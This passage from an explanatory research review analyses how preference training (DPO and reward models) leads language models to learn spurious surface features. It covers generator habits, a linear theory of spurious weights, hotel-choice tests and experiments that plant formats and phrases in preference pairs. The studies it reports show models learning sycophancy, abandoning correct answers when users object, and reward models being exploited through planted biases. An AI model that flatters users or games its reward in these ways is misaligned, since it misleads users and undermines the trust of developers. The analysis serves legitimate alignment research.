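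| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, a model could get more than 80% of the labels right by counting characters. But length explains little of the difference in results. The Gemma 2 pair had the strongest length bias, yet it did as well as an OLMo 2 pair that had almost none. When OLMo 2 1B was the model being trained, the Qwen3 pairs even did better than the OLMo 2 pairs. Curci and colleagues also used a version of DPO that divides each log ratio by response length, which should weaken any reward for length.

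Larger models don't always write more. In the pairs Geng and colleagues built, the chosen responses were shorter on average. With Qwen 2.5 3B writing the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones, the averages were 709 and 777 tokens (words or parts of words). Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that had been cut off, which may partly explain why their lengths look so different.

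To look for subtler differences, Curci and colleagues examined answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They recorded 11 style features:

- the final answer in a LaTeX box (LaTeX is a typesetting language for mathematics)
- a row of hash signs before the answer
- calculator annotations
- formulas set off with double dollar signs
- formulas set off with square brackets
- a bold "answer" label
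- a plain "answer" label
- bullet points
- numbered lists
- bold text
- the number of backslashes and dollar signs

The features did not include digit density. A logistic regression then used only these features to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC was 83% for an OLMo 2 pair with little length bias and 100% for a pair that Curci and colleagues included as an extreme case.

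These scores show that style can predict the label even when length does not. But they cover only two pairs and one kind of prompt, and there is no score for the judged data to compare them with. They also show what a model could have learned, which may differ from what it learned.

### What more generators changed

If the habits of individual generators cause the problem, using more generators should reduce it, even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tried this in two ways. For "few pairs", they used the seven models from the earlier experiments other than Qwen3 4B. One of three large models wrote each chosen response, and one of four smaller models wrote each rejected response. For "more pairs", they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen.

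| Trained model | Average single pair | Few pairs | More pairs | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |
| Mean | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.01 | +2.54 |

Curci and colleagues emphasize the "more pairs" results, where three of the four models did better than with the average single pair. But besides adding generators, this version ranked them by benchmark score instead of size and used mostly different models. Only three models appear in both pools, and one of them, Gemma 2 9B, wrote only rejected responses in the smaller pool and only chosen ones in the larger.

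"Few pairs" is the cleaner test of diversity, because the ranking still follows size and the generators are familiar. It closed about 11% of the gap between single pairs and judged data, while "more pairs" closed about 28%. Even "more pairs" had a mean of 1.01 points, hardly better than the 0.95 points from one fixed pair in which OLMo 2 32B was preferred over OLMo 2 1B.

The larger pool's advantage also came entirely from IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions such as a required format. On the other six benchmarks, its mean change was +0.08 points, compared with +0.24 for the average single pair and +1.38 for the judged data. IFEval was one of the three benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used to form the tiers. Models in the top tier scored 71% to 77% on it and those in the bottom tier 16% to 47%, so the pairs may simply have provided strong training in following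 instructions. But scores did not rise comparably on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, which were also used to form the tiers.

Neither pool met the conditions under which the theory predicts that the bias disappears, which require selecting responses by their individual quality. In both pools, the label still depended on the author. In the smaller pool, each model wrote only chosen or only rejected responses. In the larger one, the three middle-tier models wrote both, but anyone who knew both authors in a pair could still identify the chosen response every time. Adding more models made their habits harder to summarize in one simple rule, but it did not make authorship less informative about the label.

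### Do the generators' habits explain the lower scores?

Curci and colleagues did not test whether adding or removing a style feature changed the benchmark results. They consider this impractical for a large, mixed dataset, because the relevant features vary with the type of prompt and can't all be listed in advance. Their case therefore rests on comparisons in which several things changed at once. The judged data differed from the fixed pairs in how many and which models generated the responses, and in how the pairs were ranked. Ranking by model size rejects the smaller model's answer even when it is better, an error that a judge can avoid.

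The training settings also differed. High learning rates, which make each training step larger, badly damaged models trained on the fixed pairs, so Curci and colleagues also tried lower rates for those pairs to make the comparison fair. This difference probably did not cause the gap in reward accuracy, since lower rates usually slow learning.

To isolate the effect of the ranking, Geng and colleagues kept the responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B but replaced the size-based labels with GPT-4o's. The average score was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size-based ones. GPT-4o's labels did not improve the score in this case, even though authorship now predicted only 80.5% of the labels instead of all of them.

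Geng and colleagues found that a fixed pair could match judged data, which the later work contradicts. They trained models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, while the later work mostly used finished chat models. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because OLMo 2 1B had also only been through supervised fine-tuning and did not benefit from fixed pairs. The two groups also used different generators, forms of the DPO loss and benchmarks, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

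Results from safety training support Curci and colleagues' findings but suggest a different remedy. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often attacks still succeeded. Attacks succeeded most often when the chosen response always came from GPT-4o, another stronger model or a human-chosen source, and the rejected one came from the model being trained. With GPT-4o as the source, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

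Pairs did better when they consisted of the best and worst responses from a pool of 6 or 11 models, as picked by a reward model. But the safest models came from pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model ranked them. With the ranking method held constant, a single generator therefore beat a varied pool. This fits the formula, because when one model writes both responses, a feature can't distinguish their authors and can predict the preferred response only if the selection favors or disfavors that feature. All of these datasets performed about equally on general benchmarks, so the harm that Wang and colleagues found was specific to safety.

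The most direct test concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they all answered correctly, then measured how often they switched to a wrong answer after objections such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In half of Olmo's DPO data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. On the same test, Qwen3 32B switched 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

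Blank and colleagues then trained the same model on only the pairs from these two generators and got a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they reversed the labels on the same responses, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of generators from three families, the log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. On the Tülu 3 prompts, the original judged data slightly lowered sycophancy, while pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B more than doubled it.

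The pairs contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. In the full dataset, only 11 examples had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The trained model must have learned sycophancy from small differences across many pairs.

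Unlike Curci and colleagues' comparisons, this experiment holds the prompts and responses fixed and changes only which generator counts as preferred. Sycophancy, an unwanted trait of the larger model, appears or disappears with the label. This does not show that DPO taught any particular style, because sycophancy is a behaviour and not a surface feature. Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, and reversing the labels reverses every difference between the two generators at once, including quality, so the experiment cannot isolate which properties of the text carried the trait.

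## Why does training give weight to a feature that does not affect quality?

Raters' tastes and generators' habits explain why a surface feature can predict the labels. But quality predicts them too, so a model could learn to rely on quality alone. Moya and colleagues worked out what training does in a model simple enough to solve with formulas, and tested whether neural networks behave similarly.

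### A model with two features

In the simplified model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and training changes only the weights. Two features are enough to show the mechanism: quality, with weight w_q, and digit density, with weight w_s (s for spurious). Both weights measure changes from the reference model, so they start at zero. Let Δ_q and Δ_s be the chosen response's quality and digit density minus those of the rejected response. The DPO margin is then

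margin = β × (w_q × Δ_q + w_s × Δ_s)

and the loss is −log σ(margin), as before. This is the logistic regression mentioned earlier. A reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum has the same loss with β = 1, so the theory covers both methods.

We can scale each feature so that two responses typically differ by 1. If chosen responses then average 0.1 higher in digit density, the signal is weak. Assuming the differences follow a bell curve, the chosen response has the higher digit density in about 54% of pairs.

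### The first training step

Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, the change in w_s is proportional to

β × (1 − σ(margin)) × Δ_s

The middle factor is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being better. Before training, every margin is 0, so this factor is ½ for every pair. The first step, averaged over the dataset, therefore changes w_s by the learning rate times (β/2) × μ_s, where μ_s is the average of Δ_s. The change in w_q is the same, with μ_q in place of μ_s.

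This formula has no term for whether a feature affects quality. If chosen responses have more digits on average, digit density immediately gets a positive weight, whether the extra digits come from a rater's taste, a generator's habit, or a tendency of better answers to contain more numbers. If μ_s equals μ_q, the two weights grow equally in this step.

### Where the weights settle

The early weight on digits could still disappear later in training. As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident about the pairs it ranks correctly, and those pairs have less influence. To find where this process ends, Moya and colleagues replace the curve 1 − σ(z) with the straight line ½ − z/4. The error is below 0.02 as long as the margin z lies between −1 and 1. They call the situation where margins stay small the local regime. In this regime, the weights stop changing when

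Σ_qq w_q + Σ_qs w_s = (2/β) μ_q

Σ_qs w_q + Σ_ss w_s = (2/β) μ_s

or Σw = (2/β)μ in matrix form. Σ_qq and Σ_ss are the averages of Δ_q² and Δ_s², which are both 1 in the units used here. Σ_qs is the average of Δ_q × Δ_s, and it is positive when the better response in a pair also tends to have more digits. Solving for the spurious weight gives

w_s = (2/β) × (Σ_qq μ_s − Σ_qs μ_q) / (Σ_qq Σ_ss − Σ_qs²)

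The two parts of the numerator correspond to the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The part with μ_s is mean bias, meaning that chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The part with Σ_qs is correlation leakage, which occurs when the feature correlates with quality across pairs.

As an example, let β be 1, Σ_qs be 0.5 and μ_q be 0.1. The result depends on how much more digit density the chosen responses have:

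| Average lead in digit density (μ_s) | Weight on quality (w_q) | Weight on digit density (w_s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.267 | −0.133 |

The weight on digit density is negative even though chosen and rejected responses there have the same digit density on average. Better responses tend to have more digits in this example, and the chosen responses are better by 0.1 on average, so one would expect their digit density to be higher by about 0.05. Since it is no higher, the chosen response tends to have fewer digits among pairs with the same difference in quality. The model can therefore predict the labels slightly better by penalizing digits.

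"Leakage" is a somewhat misleading name. Moya and colleagues describe it as weight intended for quality leaking into spurious features, which suggests that a feature correlated with quality gets a positive weight. In the formula, a positive correlation with quality lowers the spurious weight, but it also tends to raise μ_s, so the final weight depends on which effect is larger.

Changing β does not help, because doubling it halves both weights in this formula and leaves the ratio of the digit weight to the quality weight unchanged.

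### When the spurious weight is zero

Under the main theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero if a dataset has mean bias or a correlation between spurious features and quality. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but a dataset with randomly drawn averages has zero probability of being one. In the table, the exception is a lead of exactly 0.05. Any other lead, even 0.0501, gives digit density some weight.

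But the averages in a preference dataset are not random. They result from the way raters choose. Suppose the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model in which raters give weight a to quality and weight b to digit density:

P(A beats B) = σ(a × quality difference + b × digit density difference)

When these differences are small enough for the straight-line approximation, the chosen responses' average leads are

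μ_q = ½ (Σ_qq a + Σ_qs b)

μ_s = ½ (Σ_qs a + Σ_ss b)

Putting these into the equations above gives w_q = a/β and w_s = b/β, so training reproduces the raters' weights, divided by β. The 0.05 row in the table describes raters who care only about quality (a = 0.2, b = 0). The row above describes raters who reward digits as much as quality, and the row below describes raters who dislike digits.

In general, the spurious weight is zero when

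μ_s = (Σ_qs / Σ_qq) × μ_q

In words, the condition is that the chosen responses have exactly as many extra digits as their higher quality predicts. With several features of each kind, it becomes μ_s = Σ_sq Σ_qq⁻¹ μ_q, where the symbols now stand for vectors and matrices. Labels that depend only on quality satisfy this condition to first order. The exact loss gives the same answer without the approximation, because logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the true weights when a logistic model produced the labels.

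The theorem is correct, but its rare exception is the case developers aim for, where labels depend only on quality and the model can fully represent it. This exception is also close to Moya and colleagues' own assumption that spurious features do not affect human preferences.

Moya and colleagues mention the exception in their proof only as an exact cancellation between the two channels, and do not connect it with this kind of labelling. But one of their simulations uses such labels. It has 10,000 pairs with five quality features and five spurious features correlated with them, and the labels come from a Bradley-Terry model of the quality features alone. The spurious weights rose past the value the formula predicts and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to margins that grew beyond the local regime. The rise and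 decline would also be expected if the weights were slowly returning toward zero.

The spurious weights stayed in two companion simulations, both of which break the balance by design. One set the average differences directly, and the other made the labels depend on the spurious features too.

The plain-language post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* goes further than the theorem. Besides the claim about unlimited data and correct labels mentioned earlier, it states that the spurious weight will be high whenever the correlation with true value is strong. Both claims are too strong as descriptions of where training ends up. Suppose true value is a weighted sum of features the model can represent, and pairs of every kind occur. Then a rule with any weight on digits would misrank some pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality but differ greatly in digits.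 Only a rule that ignores digits gets every pair right, so with enough training the loss favours that rule. The post also assumes that the weights change little during training, and its claims are more plausible for training that ends early.

### What upsets the balance

The most direct cause is a label that depends on the feature itself. When raters like numerals, b is positive, and the model learns it. The habits of two fixed generators, described in the previous section, have the same effect without any rater. When μ_q and μ_s are both 0.1 and Σ_qs is close to zero, the model gives quality and digit density a weight of about 0.2 each.

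Training can also give weight to a spurious feature when the model can't measure quality well. Suppose the raters again care only about quality (a = 0.2, b = 0), but the model has only a noisy estimate of it, with noise as large as the typical difference in quality between two responses. Σ_qq doubles to 2, while μ_q, μ_s and Σ_qs stay the same. The formula now gives a weight of 0.086 to the quality estimate and 0.057 to digit density, although the labels are the same ones that produced a spurious weight of zero before. Digit density gets weight because it is correlated with quality and so provides some of the information that the noisy estimate lacks.

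Language models probably often give weight to surface features because quality is harder for them to judge. Counting digits is easy, while checking a proof or a medical claim can be harder than anything else the model does. Even when a rater has an answer key and labels by correctness alone, a model that can't verify the answers will predict the labels better by using features that tend to accompany correct ones. This source of spurious weight should shrink as the model gets better at judging quality.

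Stopping training early also leaves some weight on the spurious feature. With the same raters and a perfect measure of quality, μ_q is 0.1 and μ_s is 0.05, so the first step gives digit density half as much weight as quality. If training continues in small steps, the weight on digit density peaks at 0.038, when the weight on quality is 0.123. The weight on digit density then falls toward zero while the weight on quality rises to 0.2. Falling to a tenth of the peak takes about six times as many steps as reaching the peak did.

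The correction is far slower when the feature closely tracks quality. If Σ_qs is 0.99 instead of 0.5, the two features almost always point to the same response, so few pairs show which of them matters. The weights on digits and quality both reach about 0.1, and the weight on digits takes 27 times as many steps to fall to half its peak as it does when Σ_qs is 0.5. Developers often go through a preference dataset only once or twice, so they may well stop before the correction happens.

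If a spurious feature always accompanies a quality feature, training never corrects the spurious feature's weight, because no comparison can separate the two. Moya and colleagues include such a case in a reward-model simulation with five items, where one spurious feature is present exactly when one quality feature is. In the weighted-sum model, both weights change by the same amount at every step, so if they start equal, each feature ends up with half the credit. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that no combination of features be perfectly correlated with another.

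### Why more data of the same kind does not help

As with feature accuracy, more pairs make the estimate of a weight more precise but do not change the value it converges to. In the example where both weights are 0.133, the typical error in the estimate of w_s is about 0.073 with 1,000 pairs and 0.007 with 100,000.

Moya and colleagues turn this into a general result by splitting the model's shortfall in use into two parts:

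shortfall = shift error + estimation error

The total shortfall is how much worse the model performs than it would with the best weights for the situations where people use it. Estimation error comes from the limited sample and falls roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. Shift error would remain even with unlimited pairs, because the best weights for the training data are not the best weights for use. Only pairs with different correlations between features, such as the tied pairs that Moya and colleagues propose, can reduce shift error.

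Whether more preference pairs reduce a spurious weight depends on its cause. If raters reward digits, or if the model can't measure quality well, more pairs of the same kind don't help. But if the weight remains because training stopped early, a larger dataset gives training more steps to correct it. If the labels meet the balance condition, any weight on digits learned from a finite sample is partly due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows.

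One of their simulations is hard to reconcile with the balance condition. They trained linear models on 200 to 50,000 pairs, with a correlation of 0.75 between quality and spurious features, and tested them on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the spurious features reversed. With more training data, accuracy on ordinary pairs rose slightly, while accuracy on reversed pairs levelled off just below chance. But the labels depended only on quality, so the best weights for unlimited data should ignore the spurious features, and reversing them should not reduce accuracy. The simulation limits the overall size of the weights, which can keep some weight on the spurious features, because spreading a limited total over correlated features produces larger margins than putting it all on one. It's unclear whether this limit is strong enough to push accuracy below chance.

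### Why the harm appears only under distribution shift

A model that relies on digits can do well as long as digits keep predicting the better response. If the model can't measure quality well, ignoring digits would make it less accurate on pairs like those in training. Relying on digits becomes a problem when there is a distribution shift, a change between training and use in how features occur or go together.

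The average margin shows how this happens. It is the sum of a quality part and a spurious part:

average margin = β w_q μ_q + β w_s μ_s

If both weights are 0.133 and both average leads are 0.1, each part contributes 0.0133, for a total of 0.0267. Moya and colleagues consider what happens if the quality part stays the same but μ_s changes after training:

| Digit density of the better response in use | μ_s | Average margin |
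|---|---|---|
| Higher, as in training | 0.1 | 0.0267 |
| Neither higher nor lower on average | 0 | 0.0133 |
| Lower, by as much as it was higher in training | −0.1 | 0 |

If the link disappears, digits no longer favor either response on average, but the model still gives them weight. Because digit density varies from pair to pair, it adds noise to the model's choices. With equal weights, digit density moves the margin about as much as quality does in a typical pair. If the link reverses, digits completely cancel the model's preference for better responses.

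Moya and colleagues use computer code to illustrate how a feature that accompanies correct answers in training can later accompany wrong ones. Experts may have written the correct solutions in the training data, using long and detailed code. If the model later compares beginners' programs, the long ones may be wrong, and a model that learned to favour length will tend to pick them.

A shift can also help if it makes digits an even better sign of quality after training, because the same spurious weight then raises the average margin. To first order, a shift changes the training objective by (β/2) × w_s × (the change in μ_s), which can be positive or negative.

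Preference tuning can itself produce the shift under which a spurious feature does harm. The training pairs show how people rank particular responses, while developers use the learned preferences to change what the model writes. Moya and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which a system always outputs the response with the highest score. A small weight on digits can then decide between two responses with otherwise similar scores. The search for high scores can also lead to responses with far more digits than any in the training pairs, where the link between digits and quality may no longer hold. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings, described earlier, shows how large this effect can be.

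A spurious weight can also do harm without any distribution shift. The theory measures success by agreement with the labels. If raters favor answers that contain digits, a model that learns the same bias will keep matching their labels, even when it scores an answer higher that is worse for the user.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

The formulas hold for models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features and whose margins stay small. Language models are not built this way, since training can change how they represent a feature or which features they compute.

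Moya and colleagues defend their use of a linear model partly by precedent, since earlier work on spurious features in ordinary classification also used linear models to isolate the mechanism. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues more specifically from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity and has some evidence behind it. When developers use little computing power for preference tuning, the easiest way to lower the loss may be to change how much existing features count instead of building new ones. This is plausible, but the hypothesis is about how networks store features, so it doesn't show that training changes only how much those features count.

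The requirement that margins stay small is more doubtful. It always holds at the start of training, so the result about the first step is unaffected. But with β at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a difference of only 10 between the two log ratios. If both responses have 300 tokens, an average change of less than 2% in each token's probability is enough. The near-zero loss in Wang and colleagues' safety experiments, described in the previous section, also implies margins much larger than 1.

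In simulations with large margins, Moya and colleagues found that the simple formula underestimated the spurious weights. Correcting for the flattening of the logistic curve made the formula match the simulations in most of these tests. The correction multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their relative sizes stay the same.

Moya and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not require labels to follow a Bradley-Terry model, since the formulas use only the averages in μ and Σ. This makes the theorem more general, but it also makes the balance condition easy to overlook, because the formulas apply to any combination of averages, including those that quality-only labels would not produce.

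Separating quality features from spurious ones is another idealization. Moya and colleagues say the two are entangled in real preference data, so they need to separate them to analyse training and run controlled tests. They accept that testing on natural data is an important next step.

### Tests on a neural network and a language model

To test whether the mechanism depends on the linear assumptions, Moya and colleagues first trained a small neural network to score artificial items. Each item had a hidden quality that determined the labels through a Bradley-Terry model. A second, fixed network mixed the quality and spurious features together, so the network being trained never received them separately.

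The trained network relied heavily on the spurious features. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where these features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted with it. When Moya and colleagues reversed the correlation, the network picked the better item in only about 25% of pairs. That figure stayed about the same as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

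These results support the claim that more data does not help, but the design made quality hard to measure. The ten quality features had a noise level of 1.0, while the shortcut feature had a noise level of only 0.15 and a listed strength of 6. If these settings mean what they appear to, the shortcut revealed an item's quality more than ten times as precisely as all ten quality features together, so any good predictor would rely on it. The results therefore apply less to cases where quality is as easy to measure as the spurious feature.

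The test on a language model used the choice between two hotels mentioned earlier. Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, with DPO on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance from the destination, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes did not count:

- street number
- floor number
- age of the building
- year of renovation
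- tier of the hotel chain
- size of the lobby
- number of employees

In the training pairs, these attributes followed the hotel's true value almost perfectly, with a correlation strength of 0.99. Moya and colleagues then tested the model on 2,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

| Spurious attributes in the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correlated with value, as in training | 92% |
| Not correlated with value | 74% |
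| Correlation reversed | 64% |

The model's accuracy fell by 28 points when only the attributes that did not matter changed, so it was using them. But it was still using quality too, since it chose the better hotel in nearly two thirds of pairs after the reversal. A model that used only the spurious attributes would have been wrong almost every time.

Moya and colleagues do not report how the model did on these tests before training, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop DPO caused. Llama may already have favoured recently renovated hotels from premium chains, since its pretraining data presumably included many hotel reviews and such hotels often are better in the real world. The theory concerns only what training adds to the reference model, so accuracy after training needs to be compared with accuracy before it.

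Stopping early could also explain part of the result. The model saw each pair once, in batches of eight, for a total of 625 training steps. The simplified model predicts that, at a correlation of 0.99, quality and spurious features gain almost equal weight at first and the correction takes very long. Moya and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary training data for the linear models and the small network, but not for the hotel task, so it is unknown whether a longer run on more hotel pairs would have reduced the spurious weight.

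The hotel attributes also differ from digit density in that they describe the options in the prompt, and the model's response only chooses between those options. In ordinary preference pairs, a surface feature is part of the response itself, so the model can produce more of it.

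## Do models learn a surface feature that experimenters plant in the pairs?

In ordinary preference data, it is hard to tell which features a model learned from the labels. Researchers can instead plant a surface feature, much as the hotel experiment built irrelevant attributes into its prompts. They add a phrase or format to some of the chosen responses but none of the rejected ones, then check whether the trained model favours it. To measure how much the planting contributed, they compare this model with one trained on the same data without the planted feature.

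### A few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted bold type and lists. They started with a version of UltraFeedback with 71,600 pairs, from which they had removed every example containing the format being tested. To make the planted pairs, they collected chatbot responses that contained the format and removed it from a copy of each, so the two versions differed only in formatting. They labeled the original as chosen and the copy as rejected.

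They trained reward models on the mixture, starting from Llama 3 8B, and tested each on 200 pairs built the same way. If the format had no effect, a model should prefer the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often the reward models preferred it when only one format was planted at a time.

| Planted pairs | Share of base data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
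|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, chance typically moves a result near 50% by about 3.5 percentage points. The first change for bold type is therefore small enough to be due to chance, but the 20-point jump for lists after only 100 planted pairs is not. The 57.5% in the first row suggests a slight preference for bold type even with no bold type in the preference data. Llama 3 may have acquired this preference in its earlier training.

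The planted feature barely predicts the preferred response across the whole dataset. With 500 planted pairs, a rule that picks the bold response and otherwise guesses has a feature accuracy of about 50.35%. But the rule is always right in the pairs where it applies, and the other pairs provide no evidence against it.

The two-feature model from the previous section shows why so few pairs can matter. Suppose a share f of the pairs has bold type only in the chosen response, and bold type is absent everywhere else. Then μ_s, the average difference in the feature, is f. Σ_ss, the average squared difference, is also f. The planted pairs don't differ in quality, so Σ_qs is zero and the formula for the spurious weight becomes

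w_s = (2/β) × μ_s / Σ_ss = (2/β) × f / f = 2/β

The share of planted pairs cancels out of the formula, so 100 planted pairs lead to the same final weight as 1,000. The share affects only the speed, so with a tenth as many planted pairs, the weight grows a tenth as fast. The approximation behind the formula is poor for a weight this large. With the exact loss, the weight would keep growing, but the number of planted pairs would still affect only how quickly. Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass, which may be why their results still rose with the number of pairs.

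When the experimenters planted bold type and lists in equal amounts, bold type tended to dominate. So they used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, and the resulting reward model preferred bold type in 83% of tests and lists in 80%.

These percentages measure how consistently a reward model prefers a format, but not how strongly. The two responses in a test pair have the same content, so even a bonus of 0.01 points for bold type could decide every comparison. A different test is needed to determine whether the bonus is large enough to outweigh a difference in quality, or to change what a language model writes.

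### From biased scores to biased writing

One such test is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In the 2024 preprint of *From Lists to Emojis*, selecting from up to 256 responses per prompt with the reward model trained on both planted formats raised the share of selected responses containing bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. A reward model trained without the planted pairs also increased both formats, though usually by less, so the planted pairs account for only part of the rise.

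Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 3 8B. For each of 59,000 prompts, Llama wrote five responses, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked became a preference pair for DPO. All four reward models, including the one trained without planted pairs, made Llama use more bold type and more lists. Llama used more bold type when the reward model's training pairs had planted bold type than when they had nothing planted, and more of both formats when both were planted.

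In that experiment, the model wrote all its responses before training, whereas in online training it writes new ones as it learns, and the reward model scores those too. If the reward model gives lists higher scores, the next batch contains more lists, and the responses with the most lists may win again. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a version of Llama 3 that initially used little formatting. After one round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts, the model used about as much formatting as it did after ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds added more. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also led to more formatting than ordinary DPO.

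The online runs used only reward models with planted biases. In the earlier experiment, the reward model without a planted bias also increased formatting, so it is unclear how much of the online increase came from the planted pairs. The comparison does support the narrower claim that, with the same biased reward model, online training exploits the bias more.

Reward models can learn a planted phrase as well as a planted format. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in a dataset of 700,000 pairs. They then used Gemma 2 9B to write 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and used a reward model to pick one. A reward model that ignored the phrase would pick answers with it only as often as they occurred. An ordinary reward model trained on the planted data picked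 answers with the phrase more often than a reward model trained with extra pairs designed to cancel such features.

Best-of-n sampling can make a rare phrase common if the reward model prefers it. If 5% of answers contain the phrase, at least one of 8 candidates will have it for 34% of prompts, and at least one of 64 for 96%. With 64 candidates, a reward model that always preferred the phrase would therefore raise its frequency in the selected answers from 5% to 96%.

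In both studies, the candidates already contained the feature, so the reward model only had to select it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* describes a test of whether a model writes a planted phrase by itself. The phrase "Yes, you are right." began the chosen response with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20% probability, for a feature accuracy of 80%. After reinforcement learning, the researchers generated 50 responses to each test prompt and checked whether any contained the phrase. With that many responses, a model that used the phrase only 5% of the time would still be caught on 92% of prompts.

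The check also doesn't show that preference training alone produced the phrase. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate the chosen responses, and the researchers note that it tended to produce the phrase by default after that. A model trained by imitation learns whatever is common in the chosen responses, whether or not the rejected ones share it.

Some evidence suggests that differences nobody planted carry over to the model in a similar way. *DCRM* (2025) compares a model's answers before and after preference training on data without planted features. In a case study with Llama 2, the kinds of differences that were more common between chosen and rejected responses were generally also more common between the model's new and old answers.

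### Does DPO rely more on particular words?

The reward models in the experiments on formatting and set phrases were separate from the language model. DPO instead uses an implicit reward, which scores a response by how much more likely the language model has become to produce it since training began. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of score using the same starting models, preference pairs and loss. They found that DPO's implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens in a response.

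A separate reward model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and its score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. If training changes only the weights in the sum and leaves the representations alone, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

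Here h is a response's representation, which is a list of numbers, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two lists point in similar directions. The new response gains if its representation is more aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Representations largely reflect meaning, so a training step that favours "11 times as wide as Earth" should also favour "eleven times as wide as Earth".

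For DPO, the corresponding formula compares each token in the new response with each token in the training pair. Each comparison has its own coefficient, which is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ. The coefficient can be negative because next-token probabilities must sum to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely.

Suppose that at some point in a sentence, a model gives "11" a probability of 50%, "eleven" 40% and all other tokens 10% combined. The chosen response has "11" there, and training raises the model's internal score for that token by 1. The probabilities become 73%, 22% and 5%. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward is now +0.038 for "11" and −0.062 for "eleven", although the two mean the same thing. DPO can therefore penalize a good answer for being worded differently from the chosen one.

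Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always chosen, and four that disagreed, which were always rejected. After training, both the separate reward models and the implicit rewards ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

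A model that had learned nothing about the new wordings would have been right about half the time, so an accuracy of 2% means that training had reversed the ranking. The calculation with "11" and "eleven" suggests that this can happen because making one way of agreeing more likely can make other ways less likely, and suppressing one way of disagreeing can make others more likely. The test is an extreme case because its training set has only eight responses, while real preference data contains many ways of expressing the same thing.

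The researchers also trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on real data, using UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The table shows how often each kind of score ranked the chosen response higher, averaged over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
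| UltraFeedback | Same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
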